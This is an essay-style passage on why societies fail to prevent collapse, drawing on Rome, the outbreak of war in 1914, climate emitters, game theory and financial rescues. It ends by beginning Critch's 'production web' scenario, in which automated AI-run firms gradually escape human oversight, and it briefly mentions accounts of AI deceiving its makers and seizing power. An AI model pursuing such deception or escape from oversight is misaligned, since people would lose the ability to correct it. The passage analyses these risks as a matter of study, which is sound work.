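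Rome was one of Tainter's main cases. Its early conquests paid for themselves. In 167 BC the Romans seized the treasury of Macedonia and stopped taxing their own citizens. Once they ran out of rich neighbours to plunder, they had to pay for the army and officials out of each year's harvest. Emperors paid for emergencies by putting less silver in the coins, and by about AD 270 the main silver coin was only a few per cent silver. Later emperors enlarged the army and raised taxes, and many farmers abandoned their land. Tainter (1996) concluded in *Complexity, problem solving, and sustainable societies* that problem-solving systems eventually either need growing energy subsidies or collapse.

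Nobody in this account wanted the empire to fall. The emperors commanded its army and tax collectors, but economising could be fatal. Pertinax tried to restrain the palace guard in 193, and its soldiers killed him within three months of his taking power. Simplifying was sometimes possible, though. Tainter later pointed to the Byzantine Empire, the surviving eastern half of the Roman one, which lost much of its territory in the seventh century. He says the Byzantines then cut costs by giving soldiers land in place of most of their pay.

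Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher on extreme global risks, puts more of the blame on rulers in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). "Goliath" is his name for a society built on dominance hierarchies, in which some people enforce their rank over others with violence. He argues that Goliaths arise where rulers can seize a crop that stores well, such as grain, where a small group can monopolise the best weapons, and where geography makes it hard to leave.

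On the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), Kemp called his mechanism "diminishing returns on extraction". Elites use wealth to gain power and power to gain wealth, so they take more and more from workers, neighbours and the land. At first this has benefits, particularly for those at the top. Later it leads to corruption, expensive wars, exhausted mines and fights among elites over too few high positions, until a drought, an epidemic or an invasion brings the state down. The elites could change course, but they are the best protected from the early damage and have the most to lose from reform.

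Kemp and Tainter use many of the same facts about Rome, including that a few wealthy families owned much of the land in the west and could defy the government. But Tainter thinks Rome's spending solved society's problems at an ever higher price, whereas Kemp thinks it mostly served the people who controlled it.

In *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer describes one of Kemp's cases, Çatalhöyük, a settlement founded about 9,000 years ago in what is now Turkey. For roughly a thousand years its houses were similar in size, and men and women ate the same food and did the same work. Then some houses grew larger than others. Economists estimate that inequality, measured by the Gini index, doubled in three centuries. Within a few more centuries, the people had left.

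Kemp found signs of rising inequality before almost every collapse he studied. But he also thinks that inequality rises over time in most hierarchies, so it would come before almost anything that happened late in a society's life. This weakens the case that inequality caused the collapses. Rome's level of inequality was also typical. Kemp cites an estimate that the late western empire was three-quarters of the way to the greatest inequality theoretically possible, and a study of 48 past societies whose average was about the same.

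The people Kemp blames are also replaceable. He thinks that hierarchies attract and promote people who enjoy dominating others, and that societies unwilling to exploit people lose wars to those that are willing. If so, removing one greedy ruler would mostly make room for another. Kemp himself compared Goliaths to Alexander's multipolar traps. In the simulation from *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, the largest empires all collapse from within, mainly because growing populations produce more elites than positions for them.

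Both theories rely on few cases and poor records. In the London Review of Books' *Sudden losses of complexity*, the anthropologist Edmund Leach objected that Tainter had examined only three societies in detail: the Romans, the Maya and the people of Chaco Canyon in New Mexico. New digs can also overturn a case, as with the Indus civilisation, which archaeologists had described as one centralised state until work published in the 1980s pointed to several independent ones. Leach also thought Tainter's theory was circular, because it defines collapse as a loss of complexity and then explains it by complexity. The early evidence is a problem for Kemp too. A reviewer quoted by Book Marks' *Goliath’s Curse* noted that he concedes the first part of his book contains a lot of educated guesswork.

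To choose between the two theories, researchers would need to compare how often complex but fairly equal societies failed with how often simple but very unequal ones did, including societies that survived. In a promising step cited by Kemp, the Yale archaeologist Peter Peregrine found that more inclusive societies coped better with past changes in climate. This supports the idea that it matters who makes the decisions, although inclusive societies may have had other advantages. The eastern Roman Empire is hard for either theory to explain, because it began with much the same institutions as the west, including great landowners, but lasted almost a thousand years longer.

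It is also unclear how many of these collapses were catastrophes for the people living through them. Kemp writes that the inhabitants of a Roman market town in Britain largely abandoned it within a lifetime, while a peasant in Spain might have noticed only that the tax collector spoke a different language. Average heights around the Mediterranean began to rise again after the Western Roman Empire fell, which suggests that the survivors ate better.

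### Whether states become more fragile with age

Larger samples avoid some of these problems. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues studied how long hundreds of premodern states lasted. Kemp, one of the researchers, gives the samples as 324 states in one database and 291 in another in his summary for the BBC, *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). The team used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age, to estimate how likely a state that had reached a given age was to end in the following year.

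If that risk never changes, an old state is as likely as a young one to last another century. The table uses illustrative rates to compare a constant risk of 0.5 per cent a year with one that climbs steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 per cent over two centuries and then stays there.

| Century of the state's life | Chance of surviving it, constant risk | Chance of surviving it, rising risk |
|---|---|---|
| First | 61% | 70% |
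| Second | 61% | 52% |
| Third | 61% | 45% |

An earlier study of 42 empires had found that their risk of ending stayed constant as they aged. Scheffer and colleagues instead found, in both databases, that the risk rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. The rise remained when they excluded dynasties, which often end in quarrels over succession. According to Washington State University, a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, so hardly anyone lives past 100, while a few states last much longer than average.

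An "ending" in these data is often much less than a collapse. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) has a full list of more than 440 states, and its endings include coups, changes of dynasty and changes of political form, such as Rome's move from republic to empire. Kemp later said only a small share of the endings were collapses. He also left out 30 societies whose dates or status as states were too doubtful, including the Maya, the Indus civilisation and Easter Island, three of the best-known cases in books about collapse.

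States that failed quickly are the least likely to have left a record, which could make young states look safer than they were. Suppose the true risk is constant and 22 per cent of surviving states end in every 50-year period. If historians missed half of the states that ended before their fiftieth year, only about 12 per cent of recorded states would seem to have ended that young. The *Cliopatria* database compared the lifespans of nearly 700 large states but left out all that lasted less than 50 years. But missing short-lived states would mostly distort the first few decades, so they are unlikely to explain a rise in risk that continues for two centuries.

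The levelling off is ambiguous too. If some states are sturdier than others from the start, the weak ones tend to fail first. The average risk among the survivors can then stay flat even as each grows more fragile.

This doesn't settle the argument between Tainter and Kemp, since Scheffer and colleagues list growing complexity, inequality, extractive institutions and environmental damage as possible causes. Scheffer said in Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) that different forms of government had very similar chances of survival, which counts against Kemp, who blames oligarchy. However, most premodern states were oligarchies or monarchies, so they offer little contrast. A pattern that recurs across hundreds of states under very different rulers does suggest a structural cause, but it doesn't show that no ruler could have saved a particular state.

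### The outbreak of war in 1914

On 28 June 1914, in Sarajevo, a Bosnian Serb named Gavrilo Princip shot dead the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. A week later Germany's emperor, Wilhelm II, promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia even if Russia intervened. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and Russia, Serbia's protector, ordered general mobilisation two days later. By 4 August, Germany, France and Britain were also at war.

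The historian Fritz Fischer caused an uproar in his native Germany with a 1961 book, published in English as *Germany's Aims in the First World War*. He drew attention to a programme prepared in September 1914 for Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg. The programme called for taking territory from France, making Belgium a dependent state and putting central Europe under German economic leadership. Fischer argued that German leaders had wanted Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia, had knowingly risked a European war, and so bore a large share of the responsibility.

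In *War of Illusions* (1969), Fritz Fischer went further, arguing that Germany's leaders had been working towards such a war since December 1912. At a meeting with Kaiser Wilhelm II that month, the army's chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, said that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came the better.

The evidence for a long-standing plan is weak. The September programme was written five weeks after the fighting began, so its aims may have arisen from the war. Bethmann Hollweg was not at the 1912 meeting, and an admiral who was there wrote in his diary that the result was almost nothing. Critics also complained that Fischer had paid too little attention to what other governments wanted, so he could not show that Germany's ambitions were unusual.

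Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) closely examines all the governments. Serbian officers had armed the assassins. France had encouraged Russia to stand firm, and Russia was the first great power to order general mobilisation. Inside each government, ministers, monarchs and generals competed to make policy, so the other governments had to guess what it intended. Clark concluded that the outbreak of war was "a tragedy, not a crime", and that leaders brought it about together without grasping how terrible the war would be.

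Historians including John Röhl and Annika Mombauer replied that Clark understates the importance of decisions made in Berlin and Vienna. Germany promised Vienna its support when it could have urged restraint, and later helped frustrate British proposals for mediation. The term "sleepwalkers" also fits poorly, because Clark's own book records that these leaders discussed the danger of a general war and went ahead, which in legal terms is closer to recklessness than to accident.

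Proving Fischer's stronger claim, about intent, would take clear evidence from before the crisis that German leaders had decided on a European war, and nobody has found any that most historians accept. The prevention test is easier to apply because we can compare an earlier case. In February 1913 Bethmann Hollweg urged Austria-Hungary not to attack Serbia, and it did not. A similar message in July 1914 would probably have prevented the war that summer. Austria-Hungary could have prevented it by not attacking, and Russia might have kept the war local by staying out. If Clark is right to spread the responsibility widely, several governments may each have been in control.

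Alliances and an arms race might have produced another crisis soon afterwards, as a defender of the structural view can argue, but that crisis need not have led to a general war. Europe had come through crises in 1905, 1911 and 1912–13 without one. Even governments in a dangerous rivalry usually have reason to settle, since war harms both sides, and political scientists have separate theories of why bargaining fails.

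The railway timetables that supposedly left governments no choice may have been more flexible than claimed. On 1 August Wilhelm briefly believed that Britain would keep France out of the war, and he told Moltke, his chief of staff, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke answered that the plan had taken a year to prepare and could not be changed. After the war Hermann von Staab, a general who had run the army's railway section, published a detailed argument that it could have been changed. If Staab was right, Moltke's mistaken belief about the timetable stopped the emperor.

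### Who makes climate change

In 2013 Richard Heede of the Climate Accountability Institute released Carbon Majors, a database that traced carbon emissions to 90 producers of coal, oil, gas and cement. The British think tank InfluenceMap now updates it every year. According to Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies*, 36 companies accounted for half of the world's fossil-fuel emissions in 2023, and 32 did a year later. The five largest emitters, all state-controlled, produced 18 per cent, while the five largest investor-owned companies, including ExxonMobil and Shell, produced 5.5 per cent.

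The database counts the fuel that each company extracts and the carbon released when somebody burns it. Most of that carbon comes from customers' cars, boilers and power stations, so one could just as correctly assign the same tonnes to drivers or countries. The figures also don't show how much emissions would fall if a company shut down.

Kemp called such producers "Agents of Doom" in a 2021 essay of that name, in which he argued that a small number of powerful states and companies create most catastrophic risks, including those from fossil fuels and nuclear weapons. Oil companies prefer to emphasise demand, and the head of the American Petroleum Institute has called the next ten years "the Demand Decade". In DeSmog's *Just 36 Companies Drove Half the World's Climate-Altering Emissions in 2023* (2025), Emmett Connaire, who works on Carbon Majors, said the companies can't blame the world's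 need for fuel when they are among the most obstructive opponents of climate policy.

The structural reply is that a producer who quits is replaced. If a company stops pumping oil, the price rises, other producers pump more, and customers use a little less. The fall in total consumption, for each barrel withdrawn, is

*d* / (*s* + *d*)

where *d* measures how strongly customers respond to the price and *s* how strongly the other producers do. If they respond equally, rivals replace half of each lost barrel. If the other producers respond three times as strongly, they replace three-quarters.

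Real cases suggest that when some oil producers cut output, others replace part of it, and replace more as time passes. In late 1973 Arab producers cut their output, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months because nobody could fill the gap quickly. But when Saudi Arabia cut its output by about two-thirds between 1981 and 1985 to support the price, the price still fell, partly because Britain and Mexico were pumping more. Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus, of the Stockholm Environment Institute, estimated in 2018 that each barrel California left in the ground would reduce world oil use by between 0.2 and 0.6 barrels. Selling an oilfield, unlike closing it, can leave it producing. When BP left Alaska in 2020, it sold its business there to Hilcorp, which kept pumping.

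If the California estimate held for all fuels, closing the five largest investor-owned producers would reduce world emissions by 1 to 3 per cent. That would be a very large cut for five companies, but it would not stop climate change, so no company passes the prevention test for controlling the climate. Concentration makes a joint solution easier to imagine, because an agreement would need 32 producers rather than billions of customers.

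The argument that rivals would replace any fuel a producer stopped selling is a weaker excuse for its lobbying. Governments could limit fossil fuels for everyone at once, so that no rival could fill the gap, and many producers have lobbied against such limits. At the UN climate summit in Brazil in November 2025, more than 80 countries backed a plan for moving away from fossil fuels, but producing countries blocked it. Countries that opposed the plan controlled 17 of the 20 largest emitters. These summits decide by consensus, so a few governments can stop an agreement, although none can produce one alone. Better evidence on replacement would show how much a company's output matters, but to judge its lobbying, researchers would also need to know which laws would have passed without it.

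### Many hands and organisations that act

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the name "the problem of many hands" to a difficulty common to all three disputes. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson thought each official should answer for their own contribution, unless they could not have known better or had no real choice. He rejected both blaming the person at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole. He also did not accept "someone else would have done it" as a general excuse, because everyone involved could then use it.

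People can be at fault without being in control, like the households around the lake. An oil executive can be to blame for misleading the public about climate change even if the climate would be much the same without her. Wilhelm was one of many people who helped cause the war, but one of the few who could have prevented it with a single refusal.

Individual contributions sometimes seem too small to account for what an organisation did. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can be an agent in its own right if it forms views, has aims and acts on them in a reasonably consistent way. Its views may differ from those of its members. Suppose a company's three directors will pay for a safety device only if the danger is serious and the device works.

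| | Is the danger serious? | Does the device work? | Should we buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Director A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Director B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Director C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's answers are consistent, but the three majority answers contradict each other. To act consistently, the company must set aside one of them. If it follows the first two, it buys a device that two of its three directors voted against.

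Pettit has cited the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. The disaster killed 193 people. An official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company, but a prosecution for manslaughter failed because no sufficiently senior person was individually guilty. Treating the company as an agent allows it to be held responsible in such cases. It may also let guilty individuals shift blame onto the company, so List and Pettit hold that the organisation's responsibility is in addition to its members' own.

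If organisations count as agents, they too could be in control of a system, but only if they can form a view and act on it. An oil company can do this, but the world's 32 largest producers are not collectively an agent because they have no common procedure for making decisions. The western Roman government could barely act as an agent in the fifth century, when rival generals often ruled on behalf of emperors who had come to the throne as children.

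The German government could act as one agent when it promised Austria-Hungary its support in early July 1914, but by the end of the month its ability to do so was doubtful. Bethmann Hollweg was urging Vienna to accept mediation while Moltke was urging it to mobilise against Russia, and the Austrian foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, asked who was in charge in Berlin.

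## Whether a capable agent would step in

An intelligent agent can prevent every collapse only if it meets four conditions each time. It has to notice the danger early enough, care about the outcome, have the power to change it, and act despite the drawbacks and the chance that somebody else will act instead.

Any of the four can be missing. AWS did not know about the fault in its own software. By Kemp's account, the elites of failing states were too well protected to mind the early damage. A single household could not save the polluted lake. Canada's fisheries minister had the power and eventually the right advice, but held back because acting would have eliminated jobs. These cases show that a capable agent would not necessarily step in.

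The weaker claim that capable agents usually step in is harder to dismiss. If each of the four conditions holds nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four hold together about 66 per cent of the time. Having several capable agents makes it more likely that one will step in, unless they all fail for the same reason or each waits for the others. Greater intelligence helps an agent notice danger and may help it find an option that everyone else has overlooked, but it does not make the agent care about other people or want to take on a burden that others might take on instead.

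### Waiting for someone else

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses a game in which one person's action is enough to save a whole group. Suppose *N* neighbours smell gas. Anyone who reports it loses *c* in time and trouble, but if nobody does, each neighbour loses a larger amount, *b*. Everyone would rather call than let the building burn, but would prefer someone else to call. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, no choice is best regardless of what the others do.

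The game has an equilibrium for each neighbour in which that person calls and the rest do nothing. But Diekmann (1993) notes that groups can't usually reach one of these without coordinating. If the neighbours can't talk and are all in the same position, the natural prediction is that each of them does nothing with the same probability, *q*. Calling costs *c* for certain. Doing nothing costs *b*, but only if the other *N* − 1 neighbours also do nothing, which has probability *q*^(*N* − 1). In equilibrium both choices must cost the same on average, since otherwise everyone would pick the cheaper one. So

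*b* × *q*^(*N* − 1) = *c*, which gives *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N* − 1)).

The chance that all *N* neighbours do nothing is *q*^*N*, or

(*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1)).

The table shows the results when a call costs a fifth of what each neighbour stands to lose.

| Number of neighbours | Chance that a given neighbour calls | Chance that nobody calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
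| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 2% | 20% |

These neighbours already reason perfectly, so more intelligence would not help them. Each loses *c* on average, as much as if they had all called, although one call would have been enough.

The chance that nobody acts is never more than *c*/*b*, however large the group. If the harm to each neighbour would be a thousand times the burden of making a call, that chance is at most one in a thousand. The volunteer's dilemma is therefore a poor explanation for a huge disaster that one person could have prevented with little sacrifice. It is more plausible where acting requires a large sacrifice, as for an employee who would lose her career by exposing a dangerous product.

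People also do better than the theory predicts. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as expected, but that larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer at all. They could explain this by adding some randomness to their model of people's choices. If 100 people each have an independent 5 per cent chance of acting, the chance that nobody acts is about 0.6 per cent.

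Some people want to be the one who helps. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) reports an experiment in which everyone in a group received $10 except one member. Any of the others could help that person by giving up $1, or $4 in some versions, and only the first to volunteer had to pay. Depending on the version, between 15 and 36 per cent volunteered at the first possible instant. Even at 15 per cent, a crowd of 30 is more than 99 per cent likely to contain someone like this. But such people can't rescue a group that needs most of its members to contribute. And between 17 and 42 per cent of people refused to help when they were the only one who could.

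### What bystanders do

The best-known evidence that people wait for others to act is an experiment that the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968. Each student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom with recordings that seemed to be other students. One of the voices then appeared to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else was listening, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought there was one other listener and 31 per cent of those who thought there were four.

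Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility, an explanation that researchers later applied to teams of AI coders. The experiment shows that individuals hold back when they think others are present, but not that a victim is less likely to get help in a group. If five real listeners had each gone for help with a probability of 31 per cent, independently of one another, at least one would have gone 84 per cent of the time, almost exactly the figure for a lone listener.

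Outside the laboratory, groups of bystanders usually help. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) examined security-camera footage of 219 conflicts in public places in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander did something to help in nine out of ten conflicts, and this was more likely when more people were present. PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10 public conflicts* notes that the researchers counted small acts such as a calming touch, and that the footage came from areas full of bars, where some bystanders may have been drunk. Whatever drew a larger crowd may also have made help more likely.

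The footage is good evidence that people don't generally stand by when they see a fight. But everyone on the street could see what was happening, and a single person could do something useful about it. Neither is true of a shrinking fish stock or a build-up of bad loans.

### Why helpful bargains fail

An agent that can't prevent a disaster alone may be able to pay others to help. The economist Ronald Coase gave the classic argument for optimism in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). Suppose waste from a mill costs a fishery $500 a month, and a filter would cost the mill $300. If the law lets the mill pollute, the fishery can offer it $400 to run the filter, which leaves both of them $100 better off. If the law protects the fishery, the mill will buy the filter. The filter runs in either case, provided the law is clear and bargaining costs nothing.

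If Coase's conditions held everywhere, people could always avoid a collapse that did more harm than preventing it would, because those who gained from prevention could compensate those who lost. Coase knew that real bargaining is often expensive, and much of his article is about what to do when it is. An agreement to install filters on the lake with a thousand fish farms would need a thousand signatures, and an owner who refused to sign would still benefit from everyone else's filters.

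Two parties can fail to agree even when nothing hinders their talks. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) considers a seller and a buyer who each know what an object is worth to themselves but not to the other. The seller gains by overstating this value, and the buyer gains by understating it. The paper proves that no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does. The proof assumes that the ranges of possible values overlap, that either party can refuse to take part, and that no outsider subsidises the deal.

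Suppose the object's value to the seller and its value to the buyer are each equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. Both name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of her value plus $25, and the buyer offers two-thirds of his plus $8.33. If the object is worth $40 to her and $60 to him, she asks for $51.67 and he offers $48.33, so they miss a deal that would have made them $20 better off in total.

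These traders reach a deal only if their values differ by at least $25, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure would produce a larger total gain on average. The traders miss 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales but only 16 per cent of the possible gain, because the deals they miss are the least valuable. An outsider could make every worthwhile sale possible with a subsidy of at least $16.67 per negotiation, which is as much as the average gain from trading.

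Later work makes the result look less bleak. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that trade can capture at least half of the possible gains despite private information if the typical buyer values the object more than the typical seller does. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, found that fully efficient trade is possible if the parties dislike risk enough. If both parties know that a deal is worth far more than any value either could be hiding, they can agree on a price. Private information is therefore a weak explanation for why two parties would allow an enormous disaster that they both saw coming.

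A group may fail to act because each member has a reason to understate how much a project is worth to them. This is a better explanation in large groups. The economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite studied groups that must pay for something jointly, where the cost rises with the size of the group and every member has to agree. They showed in 1990 that the chance of success can fall towards zero as the group grows, even if the project is worth more than it costs.

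### Promises that nobody can enforce

War is a hard test of Coase's optimism because both sides know beforehand that fighting will be expensive. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates the puzzle with two states that must divide $100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it, but the war costs each of them $20. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each state, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Even a state that rationally prefers war to giving in should prefer one of these bargains to war.

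Two states can fail to reach a bargain because they disagree about who would win. If both are certain of victory, each expects to make $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. They could compare their information, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, so neither can simply believe the other.

Fearon's other main explanation is that both sides sometimes know a bargain would be better than war but can't trust each other to keep it. Neither side has to be mistaken for this to happen. In a simplified version of his model, a declining state and a rising state will divide $100 this year and another $100 next year. If they fight now, the winner gets both sums, and the declining state has an 80 per cent chance of winning. By next year its chance will have fallen to 20 per cent. A war costs each side $20.

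| | Declining state | Rising state |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | $140 | $20 |
| A bargain that both prefer to war | $150 | $50 |
| The best peace the declining state can count on | $100 | $100 |

For the bargain to work, the rising state must hand over $50 next year, in addition to this year's $100. But fighting next year would be worth nothing to the declining state, so the rising state could safely keep the $50. The declining state can foresee this, so it attacks now. An adviser, human or AI, who explained this to both governments would not solve the problem, because both already understand it. They need a way to make the rising state's promise to pay next year binding.

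A large advantage from striking first can have the same effect. If whoever attacks first wins three times out of four, then each side in the original $100 dispute would need at least $55 to make waiting worthwhile, and there isn't enough money for both. Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings can't keep the peace here as they do in many prisoner's dilemmas, because the victim can't retaliate later.

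Fearon does not think first-strike advantages are usually large enough to cause a war alone. He thinks fear of a rising rival is more common, and gives 1914 as an example. German leaders worried about Russia's growing army, and no one could have enforced a Russian promise to use its future strength gently in the Balkans. He thinks this made Berlin more willing to risk war, but doubts it was enough to cause one. He gives less weight to disputes over things that can't be divided, such as a throne, and Powell (2006) argues that these are also commitment problems.

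The model treats each state as a single rational actor, which the German government of late July 1914 was not. Leaders may also be irrational, or may start wars that harm other people rather than themselves. These complications add more ways for a bargain to fail, but Fearon shows that even without them, intelligence and good information aren't enough to secure one.

### Knowing enough to help

Sometimes no single agent knows enough to step in. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local and scattered among millions of people. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and people who use tin start to use less of it without knowing about the closure. A planner would have to collect all these local facts before acting, and many would be out of date by the time they arrived.

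Inshore fishers saw signs of the northern cod's decline that the government's scientists missed. A more intelligent scientist with the same data might have been just as wrong, though she might have thought to ask the fishers.

Hayek was arguing against planning a whole economy, and preventing one disaster usually takes much less knowledge. The exchange did not need to know who was selling or why for its pause to halt the flash crash. Scattered knowledge matters more when an intervention has to change how people live or how an ecosystem works.

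Powerful agents have made things worse by stepping in without such knowledge. In 1958 the Chinese government told its citizens to kill sparrows because the birds ate grain. Sparrows also eat insects, and by 1960 the government had taken sparrows off its list of pests. By then, insects had damaged harvests during one of the worst famines in history, although other government policies did much more to cause the famine.

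The US Forest Service made a mistake whose harm took longer to appear. In 1935 it adopted the goal of controlling every forest fire by 10 a.m. the day after someone reported it. In many dry western forests, frequent small fires had kept the undergrowth thin. Putting them out let fuel build up, and later fires burned more fiercely, though a warming climate has also contributed. The people behind both policies noticed a problem, cared about it and used their power to act. An agent that waits because it isn't sure what its intervention would do may therefore be showing good judgement.

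### The rescue of Long-Term Capital Management

In September 1998 the American hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was close to bankruptcy. Its partners included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton. The fund had begun the year with less than $5 billion of its own money and more than $100 billion in loans. It lost most of its capital after Russia defaulted on its debts in August.

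If LTCM had failed, its lenders and trading partners would have rushed to sell the same kinds of assets, pushing prices down further. Each firm would have preferred the others to pay for a rescue. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York called the heads of the main firms to its offices, and on 23 September fourteen of them agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90 per cent of the fund. Bear Stearns refused to contribute. The rescue used no public money, and the firms later got their investment back.

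The firms were able to reach this agreement partly because they were few enough to fit in one room, had days to negotiate, and dealt with each other constantly. By the fund's own estimate, its 17 largest trading partners could have lost between $3 billion and $5 billion in total if it had defaulted, so they had a financial interest in paying for a rescue. The New York Fed could not force anyone to contribute, but it could bring together rivals who might otherwise have waited for each other to act.

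It is less clear how much damage the rescue prevented. The investor Warren Buffett and two partners had offered to buy the fund, so it might have survived without the banks' agreement. Critics also argued that the rescue encouraged other firms to take large risks by leading them to expect similar help.

The same method failed ten years later. The weekend before Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, the New York Fed again called together the heads of the big banks, who provisionally agreed to finance some of Lehman's worst assets so that the British bank Barclays could buy the rest. But Barclays could not guarantee Lehman's trades without a shareholder vote, and the British regulator would not waive that requirement. This time the losses were much larger, many of the potential rescuers were in trouble themselves, and a foreign regulator had to approve the deal.

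### The Montreal Protocol

Countries also cooperated to stop the destruction of the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage it. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which eventually led to a worldwide ban on CFCs. Scientists now expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

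No country could have repaired the ozone layer alone, but the cost of acting was unusually low. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, endorsed international limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell substitutes. American government economists calculated that cutting CFCs would be worth many times its cost to the United States, mainly by preventing skin cancer, even if other countries did nothing. The United States, which had the most influence over the treaty, therefore did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

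The treaty's designers also changed other countries' incentives. Besides the trade restrictions, governments agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the switch away from CFCs, the kind of compensation Coase's argument calls for. Any further CFC emissions also did more damage, so negotiators didn't have to guess a threshold, which is where so many of Barrett and Dannenberg's groups failed.

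Both successes count against the view that large groups can't save themselves. In each, someone with influence brought the others together and found an arrangement worth joining. Fossil fuels are harder to deal with than CFCs because far more of the economy depends on them and exporting countries would lose much income.

### Seeing a risk and being able to remove it

In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Bank of England describes a risk that it can see much better than it can control. The Bank warns that AI financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread. The large technology companies that run AI data centres will issue more than $305 billion of bonds this year, over twice as much as last year, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing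 Poses Threat to Financial Stability* (2026). Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) puts their total financial exposure at more than $4 trillion.

The Bank's Financial Policy Committee is responsible for finding risks to the British financial system and removing or reducing them. It has expert staff, and some companies outside Britain have given it data voluntarily. But most of the borrowing takes place abroad, and the Bank can't tell an American company to borrow less. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), a transcript of a parliamentary hearing in July, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said that any AI bubble would be mainly outside the UK but that the effects of its bursting "would wash over" the country. The Bank can test whether British banks would survive, and it can make them hold more capital, the shareholders' money that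 absorbs losses.

*Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Milliken and Seers, 2026) reports that, on the day of the warning, the Bank also announced plans to lower the capital requirements of some British lenders. Bloomberg puts the reduction at 0.3 percentage points, enough to free about £100 billion for lending. The Bank judges that British banks are resilient and wants them to support the economy, so the plan may not be a mistake. But it reduces the banks' protection if the Bank has underestimated how far AI losses could spread. Even when the Bank is worried about a risk, it also has to consider the economic cost of guarding against it.

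The Bank has more power over hedge funds that buy British government bonds with borrowed money. In September 2025 it published ideas for limiting this borrowing, including a rule that would make the funds put up some of their own money for every purchase. Some firms objected that this would raise costs and make the bonds harder to trade. Ten months later the Bank was still considering their replies, and one of its directors told the July hearing that new measures would take time. Stephen Blyth, a committee member who used to trade such bonds, supported the rule. He called the objection "a very effective lobbying argument" and said he would have made it himself in his old job.

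## How people could lose influence to AI without a takeover

In two well-known accounts of AI catastrophe, companies, governments and ordinary people hand more and more work and decisions to AI because each of them gains by it, until people no longer have the means to change course. Neither account has a culprit, unlike the many in which, for example, a terrorist uses AI to design a weapon or an AI system deceives its makers and seizes power.

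### The production web

Andrew Critch published one of these accounts in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. His example of a robust agent-agnostic process is a group of people walking to a restaurant. It is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter who walks in front. Talking one person out of going can be harder than persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere. Critch suspects that some dangers from AI are similar. Fixing or shutting down one company's system might achieve little, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all the companies compete.

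His main example is an imagined future that he calls the production web. It develops in six steps.

1. Several technology companies sell software that can do most of a manager's job, including settling disputes among staff. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads to nearly every industry.
2. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mostly with each other, because they can make deals faster that way. Together with robotic factories that can build almost anything, they no longer need supplies from anyone else.
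3. One of these companies develops software that does engineers' work, including improving the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers, who leave with generous payoffs.
4. Ordinary banks are too slow for the companies, so they pay each other in digital currencies. Regulators lose the records that would have told them what the companies were doing.
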